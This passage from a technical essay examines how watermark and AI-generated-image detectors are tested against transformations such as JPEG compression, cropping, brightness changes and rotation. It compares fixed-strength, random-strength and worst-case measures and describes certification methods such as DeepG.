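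A stronger reversal is possible when the image has already been saved as a JPEG. Suppose a website saved a watermarked image at quality 50, and a coefficient with a step of 16 was rounded to 32. Saving it at quality 50 again changes almost nothing, because 32 is already a multiple of 16. Saving it at the milder quality 60, where the step is 13, changes 32 to 26. The effect requires the 8×8 blocks to line up in both saves, and cropping can shift them.

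Something similar happens with crops when a decoder reads the image in 8×8 blocks. Removing 8 columns from the left edge deletes one column of blocks and leaves the others whole, whereas removing 4 columns splits every block in two. The smaller crop therefore does more harm unless the decoder searches for the right alignment.

In resizing, whole-number factors can do less damage than fractional ones. The simplest method, which copies the nearest old pixel, doubles an image by turning each pixel into a block of four equal ones, without losing information. Enlarging by a factor of 1.1 repeats only about every tenth row and column, which breaks up a regular pattern. This may not hold for methods that average pixels. For example, halving an image by averaging groups of four pixels erases the chequerboard mark completely. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* includes resizing to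 four sizes, and most of its scores drop sharply at the smallest, so its results follow the usual pattern of stronger transformations doing more damage.

These arithmetic examples show that reversals can happen. Measuring how often they happen in practice would require sweeps with closely spaced settings and results for each image.

Training could also produce dips if a network handles the strengths it trained on but does worse in between. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) looked for this effect in classifiers of point clouds, which are three-dimensional shapes made of points. Two classifiers differed in accuracy by an average of 10.3 percentage points at 12 angles that matched the training steps and 10.1 percentage points at 24 other angles. Training at set angles evidently carried over to the angles between them. Point clouds have no pixels to interpolate, so the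 result applies only loosely to images.

### Settings with two severe ends

Brightness factors can be below or above 1, and which end of the range is more severe depends on the image. Suppose a benchmark allows factors from 0.4 to 2, and the test set consists of a snow scene with pixel values around 200 and a night scene with values around 60. The watermark moves pixels up or down by two grey levels in the snow scene and by one in the night scene, where changes show more easily.

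| Scene and marked pixel values | After factor 0.4 | After factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, 198 and 202 | 79 and 81: mark survives | 255 and 255: mark lost |
| Night, 59 and 61 | 24 and 24: mark lost | 118 and 122: mark survives |

Doubling the pixel values pushes the snow scene past 255, the highest value a pixel can have, so every marked pixel becomes equally white. Darkening shrinks the mark in the night scene until rounding removes it. Testing at only one end of the range shows half of the images failing, even though every image fails somewhere in the range.

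The ends of a range can also be hard to compare. A factor of 0.5 is as far from 1 as 1.5 is when measured by difference, but as far as 2 is when measured by ratio. Contrast and saturation have the same problem. Hue is worse because colours form a circle. A shift of 350° is nearly the same as a shift of 10° in the opposite direction, so the largest values are among the mildest settings. The same is true of rotation over a full circle.

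Such choices can affect published results. One of the watermarks Gowal and colleagues test does better on the colour transformations at their "worst" settings than at random ones.

### Where monotone failure is a fair assumption

The safest cases are those in which the stronger transformation is equivalent to the milder one plus further damage. Gaussian blur is an example. Its widths add as squares, so blurring with a width of 3 and then a width of 4 has the same effect as blurring once with a width of 5. A detector given the width-3 copy could add the extra blur itself, so the best possible detector does at least as well on that copy as on the width-5 copy. Real detectors fall short of that ideal, so failure is likely, but not certain, to be monotone.

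The same reasoning applies to added Gaussian noise, on average over the random draws, and to crops in which each smaller window lies inside the larger one. It does not apply to rotation, because no further processing can turn the blurred pixels of a 5° copy into the intact pixels of a 90° copy. It also does not strictly apply to JPEG compression, because in the example above, quality 50 makes 32 and 37 identical, while quality 33, applied to the original values, keeps them different.

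Gu and colleagues tested nine distortions besides translation, including noise, blur and JPEG compression, and found that average robustness generally fell as the strength increased. In *Where is the Watermark?*, the AUC under noise falls from 0.91 at a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.81 at 0.08. Because these results are averages, they support only the claim that the extreme strength causes the most failures overall, not that it does the most damage to every image.

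Few papers publish results for each image, so it is unknown how often an image fails only at a milder strength. Small bumps in an average curve are poor evidence for or against such failures. In an early version of the point-cloud experiment, with 30 test shapes per angle, one classifier seemed to fall behind the other only from certain angles onwards. With 300 shapes per angle, *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* found the gap at every angle and attributed the earlier pattern to the small sample. Tracking individual images avoids this problem for the test set used.

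Testers can reasonably assume monotone failure for blur, noise and nested crops unless a sweep contradicts it. For JPEG compression, the assumption is fair for averages if the images were not already compressed. For rotation and translation, the measured reversals are frequent enough that testers should demonstrate monotone failure before relying on it.

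## Drawing strengths at random

A random-strength test estimates an average of the failure curve p(θ), the share of images that fail at strength θ. If the tester draws strengths with probability density w(θ), the random-strength failure rate is

R = ∫ p(θ) w(θ) dθ,

and the random-strength score, whether an accuracy or a TPR, is 1 − R. When the range consists of a few separate levels, the integral becomes a sum in which each level's failure rate counts in proportion to the chance of drawing it. Suppose a detector misses 2% of marks at JPEG quality 80, 10% at quality 50 and 30% at quality 20, and the tester picks each quality equally often. R is then 14%, although the detector doesn't fail at that rate at any of the three qualities.

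Gowal and colleagues also define their robustness score as an expectation over a distribution of transformations. Because R is an average, it can't exceed the failure rate at the worst single strength in the range. The gap between the two depends on the density w, which the tester chooses.

### One draw per image

The cheapest procedure draws a single strength θᵢ for each image xᵢ and counts the failures:

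(1/n) × [f(x₁, θ₁) + f(x₂, θ₂) + … + f(xₙ, θₙ)],

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Averaged over repeated draws, this equals R exactly, even though the tester has tried each image at only one strength. Anyone who wants to know how often the system fails across the range therefore doesn't need to run a sweep.

Drawing one strength per image does not show how the failures are spread over the images. For example, detector A might fail on every image at a tenth of the strengths, with different strengths for different images, and detector B might fail on a tenth of the images at every strength and never on the rest. In a test of 1,000 images, each detector would fail about 100 times, although A is vulnerable at some strength on all 1,000 images and B on only 100.

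Repeating the test with new random strengths distinguishes A from B. Of the 100 images that failed the first time, about 10 fail again under A and all 100 under B. Worst-of-k also uses repeated draws. It is the share of images that fail on at least one of k random strengths.

Random draws also make it harder for a system to do well merely because it trained on the tested settings. *Diversity Matters* (2026) describes a detector that identifies AI-generated images by traces of the generator rather than by a watermark. It was trained with Gaussian blur at widths of 0.5 and 1.0 and JPEG compression at qualities 50 and 70. For the test, blur widths were drawn at random from 0 to 3.0 and JPEG qualities from 30 to 100, so the network had not trained on most of the test strengths.

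### The range

Published tests of such detectors use different ranges. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) draws the JPEG quality between 10 and 75, while *Diversity Matters* draws it between 30 and 100. Suppose a detector fails on every image below quality 30 and on no others. With uniform draws, its failure rate is 31% for the range from 10 to 75 and zero for the range from 30 to 100.

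A tester can also improve the score by keeping the severe end and adding mild settings. Extending the range from 10–75 to 10–100 lowers the failure rate of the same detector from 31% to 22%. In general, if a share q of the draws from the wider range falls in the added part, where the failure rate is r, then

R(wider) = (1 − q) × R(old) + q × r.

The failure rate falls whenever r is below the old R. In the example q is 28% and r is zero.

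Measured results show the effect too. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tests its own detector, CuRe, and four others at five JPEG qualities. It reports balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on generated ones. Joining each detector's five measured points with straight lines gives an estimate of its balanced accuracy in a random-strength test over different quality ranges. The table lists these estimates for three of the detectors.

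| Balanced accuracy | Fixed at 30 | Uniform, 30–70 | Uniform, 30–100 | Uniform, 70–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 70.5% | 74.0% | 77.0% | 80.9% |
| GAPL | 74.7% | 81.1% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| CuRe | 90.4% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 92.9% |

GAPL scores more than seven points higher in the milder 70–100 range than in the harsher 30–70 range, while CuRe scores just over one point higher. CuRe's lead over GAPL therefore shrinks from almost 11 points in the harsher range to less than 5 in the milder one, so readers need to know the range to compare the two detectors.

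A system sometimes does better at a stronger setting than at the mild end of a range. In the same paper, GAPL scores 92.7% on images shrunk to half their width and height and 91.3% on images at their original size. Adding strong shrinking to the range would therefore raise GAPL's average score.

Some tests include images that the tester hasn't changed. *SlopeGuard* (2026), another detector of generated images, also draws the JPEG quality from 10 to 75, but compresses each image with a probability of only 50% and computes the score over the full test set. The score is therefore about halfway between the accuracy on untouched images and the accuracy on compressed ones. A detector with 98% accuracy on untouched images and 70% on compressed ones would score 84%. If the paper also gives the accuracy on untouched images, readers can estimate the accuracy on compressed ones by doubling the published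 score and subtracting the accuracy on untouched images: 2 × 84 − 98 = 70.

Very weak transformations have a similar effect and are harder to notice. If *Diversity Matters* draws blur widths uniformly from 0 to 3.0, a tenth of them are below 0.3. At that width, each neighbouring pixel has less than half a percent of the central pixel's weight, so the image hardly changes.

### The distribution and the scale

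R predicts how often a system will fail in use only if the strengths drawn in the test are distributed much like those in use. Uniform draws are easy to describe, but they make a 40° rotation as likely as a 2° one, which is unrealistic for someone straightening a photograph. A website's logs might provide data for a more realistic distribution, at least for uploads to that site.

A reader who knows how often each strength occurs in practice can reweight the scores in a published sweep. Suppose a website compresses 95% of its images at quality 90 and 5% at quality 30. GAPL's balanced accuracy is 89.1% at quality 90 and 74.7% at quality 30, so it would be about 88.4% on this site, assuming the images are otherwise similar. Weighting the five tested qualities equally gives 84.6%. Readers can't do this calculation if a paper publishes only the random-strength score.

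Competition organisers may have good reasons to depart from real use. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose organisers ran their own detectors to identify the most difficult types of distortion, and made the distortions harder towards the end. Such a test separates strong entries from weak ones better than a realistic mixture in which most images are easy, but its scores don't estimate how often the detectors would fail on ordinary uploads.

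*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a related contest on manipulated faces. Its two test sets both contained distortions of various strengths, and the private set added two unusual distortions and one more method of forgery. The team Ant International had the highest AUC on the public set, 0.923, but only 0.869 on the private set. The winner, ShallowReal, scored 0.922 on the public set and 0.917 on the private set. Because the private set added both distortions and a forgery method, the results don't show which caused the drop. Still, two systems with nearly equal AUCs under one test distribution can differ by about 0.05 under another.

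Even "uniform over the range" is incomplete, because it depends on the scale. Take a watermark detector that fails whenever less than half of the image area remains after a crop. One tester draws the side length of the crop uniformly from 0.5 to 1 times the original. The area is the square of the side, so the detector fails when the side is below √0.5, or about 0.707, and the failure rate is

(0.707 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 41.4%.

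Another tester draws the remaining area uniformly from 0.25 to 1. This allows exactly the same crops, but the failure rate is

(0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 33.3%.

The eight-point gap comes entirely from the scale used to draw the crop size. Drawing the side length uniformly makes a crop to a quarter of the area twice as likely as one that removes almost nothing, while drawing the area uniformly makes them equally likely. The worst case is the same for both testers because every image fails at the smallest crop.

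The gap is much larger for JPEG compression. In libjpeg, quality 75 halves the standard quantization step sizes, quality 30 multiplies them by 1.67 and quality 10 by 5. A detector that fails below quality 30 has a failure rate of 31% when the tester draws the quality uniformly from 10 to 75. If the tester instead draws the multiplier uniformly from 0.5 to 5, the failure rate is (5 − 1.67) / 4.5, or 74%. The rates differ because one quality point changes the multiplier far more near 10 than near 75, and neither scale is the right one to draw from.

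### Failures that an average hides

Suppose a detector fails to find the mark in any image rotated by between 12° and 13° but always finds it at other angles. If a test draws angles uniformly between −45° and 45°, the failing window covers one degree out of 90, so R is 1.1% and the score is 98.9%. But if someone rotated a thousand images by 12.5°, the detector would fail to find the mark in all of them.

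A small test may miss the window altogether. Each draw avoids it with probability 89/90, and 100 independent draws all avoid it with probability

(89/90)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33.

One in three such tests would therefore produce a perfect score. With 1,000 draws, a test is very unlikely to miss every failure, but the roughly 11 failures it finds still look like ordinary scattered errors if the tester publishes only the total.

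Grouping the results by strength makes the window visible again. If the tester sorts the 1,000 images into 18 groups of 5° each, every group contains about 56 images. About 11 images (20%) fail in the group from 10° to 15°, and none fail in the other groups. Narrower groups locate the problem more precisely but contain fewer images. The tester can do this analysis without rerunning the detector, provided they recorded the angle applied to each image.

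Grouping works here because every image fails at the same angles. If each image had its own one-degree failing window, scattered over the range, every group would show a failure rate of about 1.1%. The detector would look uniformly good, although every image would fail somewhere. To find these windows, a tester has to try many angles on the same image. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* reports scattered angles at which individual photographs fool a classifier, which suggests that classifiers can have this kind of weakness.

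### The rule of three

A test with no failures still says something about R. If the true failure rate is R, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − R)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no failures in 100 draws, R could still be about 3%, and with none in 1,000 the bound falls to about 0.3%. The approximation is poor for very small tests. After six draws with no failures, the exact bound is 39%, while the rule gives 50%.

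The rule puts an upper bound on the failure rate under the tester's distribution, but it can't show that no strength fails. For angles between −45° and 45°, a failure rate of 0.3% is compatible with a window 0.27° wide in which every image fails. Ten times as many draws without a failure would shrink the largest plausible window to a tenth of that width, but no finite number of draws can reduce it to zero.

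The bound also changes when the distribution does. Suppose people turn their photographs by at most 5° in either direction, with all angles equally likely. Each of these angles is then nine times as likely in use as in a test over 90°, so a bound of 0.3% in the test becomes 2.7% in use. In general, if no strength is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the failure rate in the test. If people use strengths outside the tested range, no such c exists and the test gives no bound.

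The draws also have to be independent. Fifty photographs rotated to 20 angles each don't count as 1,000 independent draws, because a photograph with a strong mark may pass at all 20. The images have to be a random sample of the kind of image the claim is about, so a test on 1,000 landscapes doesn't give a bound for screenshots.

### Combined transformations

An image on the internet may go through several transformations in a row, and random draws offer a simple way to test combinations. If a tester crops, brightens and compresses every image, each at an independent random strength, the test covers many more combinations than a fixed list could. It rarely covers the severe ones, however. The chance that all three strengths fall in the severest tenth of their ranges is

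0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

A set of 1,000 images would contain one such combination on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. A detector that always failed on these combinations would lose 0.1 percentage points on average.

The chance falls further when the tester also decides at random which transformations to apply. *SlopeGuard* combines blur, cropping, compression and noise, always in that order, and applies each with a probability of 50%. On average, 6% of the images stay unchanged, 25% receive one transformation, 38% two, 25% three and 6% all four. Only 0.05⁴ of the images, or about six in a million, receive all four with each in its most severe tenth. A tester interested in such images has to create them deliberately and report their results separately, since including them in the overall average would hide their effect.

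Gushchin and colleagues put each image in the distorted half of their test set through one to five distortions, chosen at random from different groups such as noise and compression. They draw the strength of each one independently from several levels. If there were five equally likely levels, an image with five distortions would get the top level for all of them in one case out of 3,125. Moderate distortions can add up, though, and the contest shows that random combinations need not be an easy test:

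| AUC, averaged over two test sets | Undistorted images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| MICV (ranked first) | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| INTSIG (fourth) | 0.990 | 0.913 |
| Shallow Real (ninth) | 0.995 | 0.834 |

Shallow Real had the third-highest AUC on undistorted images. It wrongly ranked a real image above a generated one in about one pair out of 200 on those images, compared with one out of six on distorted images. The organisers published results for the two halves separately, so the good results on undistorted images don't hide this drop.

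The score for distorted images still pools light and heavy distortions, and a pooled AUC can differ from the average of the AUCs at each strength. Suppose a detector gives lightly distorted real images a score of 1 and lightly distorted generated images a score of 2, while heavy distortion raises these scores to 3 and 4. At each strength, every generated image scores above every real one, so the AUC is 1. In the pooled set, lightly distorted generated images score below heavily distorted real ones. If all four kinds are equally common, a quarter of the pairs are in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.75. The pooled AUC is lower because the detector's scores change with the strength of the distortion. That is a weakness if one threshold has to serve for all images, but such a detector may still separate real images from generated ones at a given strength.

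Random tests of watermarks began with StirMark, which combines several distortions. The information hiding homepage dates its first version to November 1997. As Petitcolas and Anderson describe it, the program stretches, shears, shifts, bends and rotates the image by random amounts too small to notice. It then adds two finer displacements, one that varies slowly across the image and is greatest at the centre, and one that varies rapidly and is made of sine waves and random noise. Finally, it introduces small errors in the pixel values to imitate those of a scanner or display.

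The three watermarking products in their 1999 benchmark survived ordinary rotations far better than this distortion:

| Share of tests survived | Digimarc | University of Geneva | SureSign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation with cropping | 95% | 74% | 37% |
| Shearing, horizontal | 50% | 13% | 42% |
| Random geometric distortion | 17% | 0% | 0% |

The rotations went up to 90°, while the random distortions were almost invisible. A decoder can search for the angle of rotation and turn the whole image back, but no single rotation undoes a distortion that varies across the image. A random test is therefore not always milder than a fixed one. The test set contained only six images, so the 17% probably represents one success. If each image was distorted once, a product with no successes could have a true survival rate as high as 39%, which would still be poor for a change that people can hardly see.

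Random tests are more conclusive when a system fails them. Frequent failures under barely visible changes show that the mark is fragile, but if it rarely fails, a narrow range of strengths or an unlikely combination might still defeat it every time.

### Level 5 against random levels

Few studies test the same systems at both one severe strength and random strengths. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020) did so for detectors of face-swapped videos in *DeeperForensics-1.0*. They used seven types of distortion, including blur, noise, JPEG compression and contrast changes, each at five levels. They applied a random type to each manipulated video, at level 5 in one test set and at a random level in another. They trained five detectors on undistorted videos and measured the share of real and manipulated videos each classified correctly.

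| Accuracy | Undistorted | Level 5 | Random level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 98.5% | 87.6% | 92.4% |
| TSN | 99.3% | 91.5% | 95.0% |
| I3D | 100% | 90.8% | 96.9% |
| ResNet+LSTM | 100% | 90.6% | 97.1% |
| XceptionNet | 100% | 88.4% | 94.8% |

All five detectors score 3.5 to 6.5 points higher at random levels than at level 5. Their ranking also changes, with TSN first at level 5 and third at random levels. With about 400 videos in each test set, gaps of one or two points could be due to chance, so the change in ranking is only weak evidence that the choice of test affects which detector looks best.

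The two columns can be used to estimate the error rate at the milder levels. If the random test drew the five levels equally often, level 5 accounts for a fifth of its videos. ResNet+LSTM makes errors on 9.4% of videos at level 5 and on 2.9% at random levels, which implies an average of about 1.3% at levels 1 to 4. The same calculation gives about 4.1% for TSN. TSN may therefore be better than ResNet+LSTM under severe distortion but worse under mild distortion, which neither score would show alone.

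These accuracies probably understate the effect of the distortions. Jiang and colleagues describe applying the distortions only to manipulated videos. If they left the real videos unchanged, all the additional errors are in the manipulated half of the test set. I3D, which makes no errors on undistorted videos, would then miss 18.5% of the manipulated videos at level 5 and 6.2% at random levels.

Jiang and colleagues also trained the detectors on distorted videos. After training at level 5, the five detectors scored 96.8% to 100% on random levels, about the same as after training on random levels. This suggests that they did not overfit to level 5. But if only the manipulated videos were distorted, the detectors could have learned to treat the distortion itself as a sign of forgery, which would work at any level where they could detect it. Gushchin and colleagues rule out this shortcut by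 putting real and generated images through the same random process.

Detectors that did well on random levels did worse on a more varied test. Jiang and colleagues assembled 400 further videos from unknown face-swapping methods, distorted them several times and kept only videos that had fooled at least half of 100 human viewers. The detectors trained on undistorted videos scored 75% to 79% on this set, compared with 92% to 97% on random levels. Much of the drop may be due to the new forgery methods and the selection by human viewers, not just the distortions.

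## What "worst case" can mean

An average over random strengths can hide severe failures, which is one reason to report a "worst case" as well. But the term can refer to at least four different quantities. In the example below, they range from 0% to 75% for the same system, images and strengths.

### Four quantities

As before, f(x, θ) is 1 if the system fails on image x at strength θ and 0 if it succeeds, and p(θ) is the share of the n test images on which the system fails at θ.

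Extreme-strength failure is the failure rate at the setting s that the tester judges most severe:

E = p(s).

It answers the question of how often the system fails when every image receives that setting. Gowal and colleagues use "worst" in this sense.

The worst single strength is the one that causes the most failures when applied to all images. Its failure rate is the highest point of the failure curve:

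P = max p(θ),

where the maximum runs over the whole range. Suppose a watermark developer knows that a website recompresses all uploads at one JPEG quality, but not which one. P is the largest share of marks that the developer could lose there.

Worst-of-k is the share of images that fail on at least one of k random strengths. Let r(x) be the chance that image x fails at one random strength. The image passes k independent draws with probability (1 − r(x))ᵏ, so the expected share is

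Wₖ = (1/n) × [1 − (1 − r(x₁))ᵏ + … + 1 − (1 − r(xₙ))ᵏ].

If every picture circulated in k randomly altered copies, Wₖ would be the share of pictures with at least one failing copy.

The per-image worst case, W, uses the worst strength for each image separately. It is the average of max f(x, θ) over the images, which is the share of images that fail at one or more strengths in the range. The claim that no rotation up to 30° makes a detector miss a mark requires W to be zero. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) also defines "worst" separately for each image. A transformation that causes a wrong label counts as worse than one that doesn't, and the classifier's loss breaks ties.

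### Four images at four angles

Suppose a tester rotates images A, B, C and D by 5°, 25°, 45° and 90°, with these results:

| Image | 5° | 25° | 45° | 90° | Fails at any angle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | passes | passes | passes | yes |
| B | passes | fails | passes | passes | yes |
| C | passes | fails | fails | passes | yes |
| D | passes | passes | passes | passes | no |
| Share that fail | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 75% |

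The failure rate at the extreme strength, 90°, is 0%. A random-strength test that draws the four angles equally often has an expected failure rate of 25%, the average of the failure rates at each angle. The worst single strength is 25°, where 50% of images fail. The per-image worst-case failure rate is 75%, because images A, B and C each fail at some angle, although no single angle makes all three fail.

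For worst-of-2, A and B each fail at one angle in four, so each fails at least once in two draws with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. C fails at two angles in four, which gives 1 − (1/2)² = 12/16, and D never fails. The average is

(7/16 + 7/16 + 12/16 + 0) / 4 = 40.6%.

This assumes draws with replacement, so the same angle can come up twice. If the tester always drew two different angles, the result would be 45.8%.

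A published sweep would normally report only the shares for the four angles. From these alone, W could be anywhere from 50%, the highest share, to 100%, their sum. With more strengths, the range can be much wider in relative terms. If a sweep over 31 strengths found 1% failures at each, W could be anywhere from 1% to 31%.

### Which quantity is larger

Two chains of inequalities hold for every system, every set of images and every range:

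random ≤ worst single strength ≤ per-image worst case

random ≤ worst-of-k ≤ per-image worst case

In the upper chain, R ≤ P because the random-strength failure rate R is an average of the values p(θ), and P is the largest of those values. Let θ* be the worst single strength. An image that fails at θ* fails somewhere in the range, so f(xᵢ, θ*) ≤ max f(xᵢ, θ) for every image. Averaging over the images gives P ≤ W.

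In the lower chain, an image that fails on the first draw fails on at least one of the k draws. In symbols, 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ ≥ r, because (1 − r)ᵏ ≤ 1 − r when r lies between 0 and 1. Averaging gives R ≤ Wₖ. An image that fails on a drawn strength also fails somewhere in the range, so Wₖ ≤ W.

The worst-of-k result can be lower or higher than the result at the worst single strength. In the example, the worst single strength gives 50%, worst-of-2 gives less than that, and worst-of-3 gives 50.8%.

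A fixed-strength test can give any failure rate on the failure curve, up to P. In the example, the rate is 0% at 90° and 50% at 25°, while the random-strength rate is 25%. A test at the greatest strength is enough to find the worst case only when failure is monotone, because E, P and W are then equal.

The same reasoning applies to graded scores such as bit accuracy, except that the worst case is the lowest score. Suppose a decoder reads 90% of the bits in one image at JPEG quality 50 and 60% at quality 80, while for a second image it reads 60% at quality 50 and 90% at quality 80. The average is 75% at both qualities, but the average of each image's lowest score is 60%. If detection requires 74% of the bits, each image fails at one of the two qualities, so W is 100%. Someone who looked only at the average scores might expect both marks to survive, because 75% is above the threshold.

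### Searching for a failing strength

The per-image worst case is easy to compute when the number of possible settings is finite. JPEG has 100 quality settings, so 100 runs per image determine W exactly for a given encoder. Whole-pixel shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. But rotation angles form a continuum, so a tester cannot enumerate them all, as Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) point out in *TSS*.

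Tests usually try a grid of transformations instead of every possible one. Engstrom and colleagues combined 31 angles between −30° and 30° with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, which makes 775 versions of every image. Each failure on a grid is a real failure, so the share of images that fail at one or more grid points is a lower limit on W, the share that fail anywhere in the full range. A grid therefore gives an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

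The number of failures a grid misses depends on its spacing. Suppose an image fails only within a window v degrees wide, and the grid points are h degrees apart. If v is at least h, at least one point must fall inside the window. If v is smaller and the window is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that a point falls inside it is v/h. The 31 angles above are 2° apart, so a window half a degree wide would contain one of them only a quarter of the time. If every image had one such window, W would be 100%, but testing those angles would reveal failures in only about 25% of images.

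Halving the grid spacing while keeping the old points can only add failures. If it adds many, the first grid was too coarse. Finding no new failures is encouraging, but there may still be some in ranges narrower than the new spacing. Each halving roughly doubles the number of runs when only the angle varies, and multiplies it by about eight when the angle is combined with shifts in two directions. The grid's starting angle also matters. Steps of 45° around the full circle, starting at 0°, put four of the eight points at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, where a square image needs no interpolation. Starting from an arbitrary angle avoids this.

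Gradient search is meant to find the worst strength in fewer runs by always moving towards a higher loss, but it can stall, as it did in the tests by Engstrom and colleagues. The classifier also may not be wrong at the strength with the highest loss. Suppose it gives the correct label a probability of 45% at 8° and a wrong label 55%. At 14°, it gives the correct label 40% and two wrong labels 30% each. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so it is higher at 14° (0.92) than at 8° (0.80). But the classifier is right at 14° and wrong at 8°, so a search that ended at the highest loss would miss the failure.

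Barbany Mayor therefore ranks transformations first by whether they cause misclassification and then by loss, and replaces gradient steps with random ones. In the simpler of his two versions, the search tries a random transformation near the worst one found so far and moves there if the result is at least as bad. The step size grows by half after each success and shrinks by about 10% after each failure. When the steps become too small, they return to their original size. Random steps can jump from one peak to another, which gradient steps rarely do, but no finite number of them is guaranteed to reach every failing window.

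A tester can combine several searches by counting an image as a failure if any of them finds a failing strength. The result is still a lower limit on W because, however many angles are tested, passing at all of them doesn't prove that the image passes at every angle in between.

### How samples can prove something about a whole interval

Certification supplies that missing proof. A certificate for an image establishes that no strength in a stated interval changes the system's output. If the output was correct to begin with, the image can't count towards W. Search and certification therefore enclose the per-image worst case from both sides:

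share with a known failure ≤ W ≤ share without a certificate.

To get from a few tested angles to all the angles between them, the proof needs a limit on how fast things can change. Let m(θ) be the classifier's margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. (For a watermark detector, it would be the score minus the threshold.) The image passes as long as m(θ) is positive. Suppose the margin can change by at most L per degree:

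|m(θ) − m(θ′)| ≤ L × |θ − θ′|.

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If the margin is 0.8 at 10° and 0.6 at 12°, and L is 0.5, then the lowest value it could reach in between is

(0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 × 2) / 2 = 0.2.

This is the height at which two lines meet if each falls from one of the points toward the other at the maximum rate. It is positive, so the image passes at every angle from 10° to 12°, including the untested ones. If L were 1, the same calculation would give −0.3. The image might still pass at every angle, but proving it would require more closely spaced samples.

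The difficulty is to find a valid L that is small enough to be useful. Every layer of a neural network can amplify a change, so a simple limit for the whole path from angle to score tends to be far too large. Both DeepG and TSS, the two methods described below, instead limit how fast the rotated image changes, which follows from geometry. Take a pixel ten places from the centre. Each degree of rotation moves the point from which it takes its brightness by 10 × π/180 ≈ 0.17 pixels. If neighbouring pixels there differ by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, bilinear interpolation limits the change in brightness to √2 × 0.2 × 0.17, or about 0.05 per degree. (The √2 allows for diagonal movement.)

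### DeepG

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG, which encloses the brightness of every pixel between two straight lines. They illustrate it with one pixel of a handwritten digit, rotated by an angle φ between 0 and 0.79 radians (45°). The lower line takes three steps:

1. The software computes the pixel's brightness at five random angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The software then finds the line that fits most closely beneath these five points, 1.07 − 0.90φ. This line isn't yet a valid lower limit. At φ = 0 it gives 1.07, and no pixel can be brighter than 1.
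2. The software bounds how far the line rises above the true brightness anywhere in the interval. It measures the excess at the midpoint and adds the greatest change possible between there and the ends, which is L times half the width. Then it splits the interval and repeats the calculation on the pieces with the highest bounds, until no bound exceeds the largest measured excess by more than a tolerance of 0.02. The largest measured excess is 0.08.
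3. The software lowers the line by 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. The new line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, lies at or below the true brightness at every angle in the interval.

The software finds an upper line in the same way and repeats the process for every pixel. A separate program, the verifier, then works through the network layer by layer and computes lower and upper limits on each label's score for any image between the lines. If the correct label's lower limit is above every other label's upper limit, the network classifies the image correctly at every angle in the interval.

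The lines also allow images that no rotation produces, because pixels can take values between them that never occur together. A missing certificate may mean that the classifier gets the image wrong at some angle, or only that the lines are too loose. Splitting the range into shorter pieces and certifying each gives tighter lines, since a short stretch of a curve is closer to straight.

Balunović and colleagues also tried 100 random rotations on each image. The percentages below refer to images that the network classified correctly when upright:

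| | Random rotations found a failure | DeepG certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), ±30° | 0% | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| Tiny photographs (CIFAR-10), ±10° | 10.8% | 87.8% | 1.4% |

W must lie between 10.8% and 12.2% for the photographs and between 0% and 12.2% for the digits, so the same certified share leaves a much wider range of possible values for the digits. Training on rotated images and on images with adversarial noise had made the networks easier to certify than ordinary networks.

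The certified share also depends on the method and on which images are counted. An older method, which bounds each pixel with a fixed minimum and maximum instead of two sloping lines, certified only 7.1% of the digits and 28.4% of the photographs. Li and colleagues give DeepG's result on the photographs as 62.5% because they count all test images, including those the network misclassifies when upright.

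### Tighter and faster certificates

Later work resolved the undecided digits. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepG's digit network on 100 images, 98 of which the network classified correctly when upright. With the ±30° range split into pieces of 6°, DeepG certified 86 of the 98. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaced DeepG's straight lines with bent ones, which follow the brightness curve more closely, raising the number to 91. With pieces of 1°, DeepG's straight lines certified all 98, so W for these images is zero, and the twelve certificates missing at 6° were due to loose lines.

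Short pieces take time, and Cohen and colleagues reduced it with a version called Super-DeepG. Instead of splitting intervals one after another, it divides each one into N equal parts from the start and lets a graphics processor check them all at once. For an interval of width T and a tolerance ε, it needs

N ≥ L × T / (2ε),

because every angle is then within T/(2N) of a midpoint, and the change over that distance is at most ε. Here L limits the gap between the pixel and the line. If the pixel changes by at most 0.05 per degree and the line by 0.03, L is 0.08. An interval of 6° and a tolerance of 0.01 then require 24 parts.

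Super-DeepG certified the 98 digits at 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG, partly because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Larger photographs are still difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, using a network with no special training for rotation, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations within ±5°.

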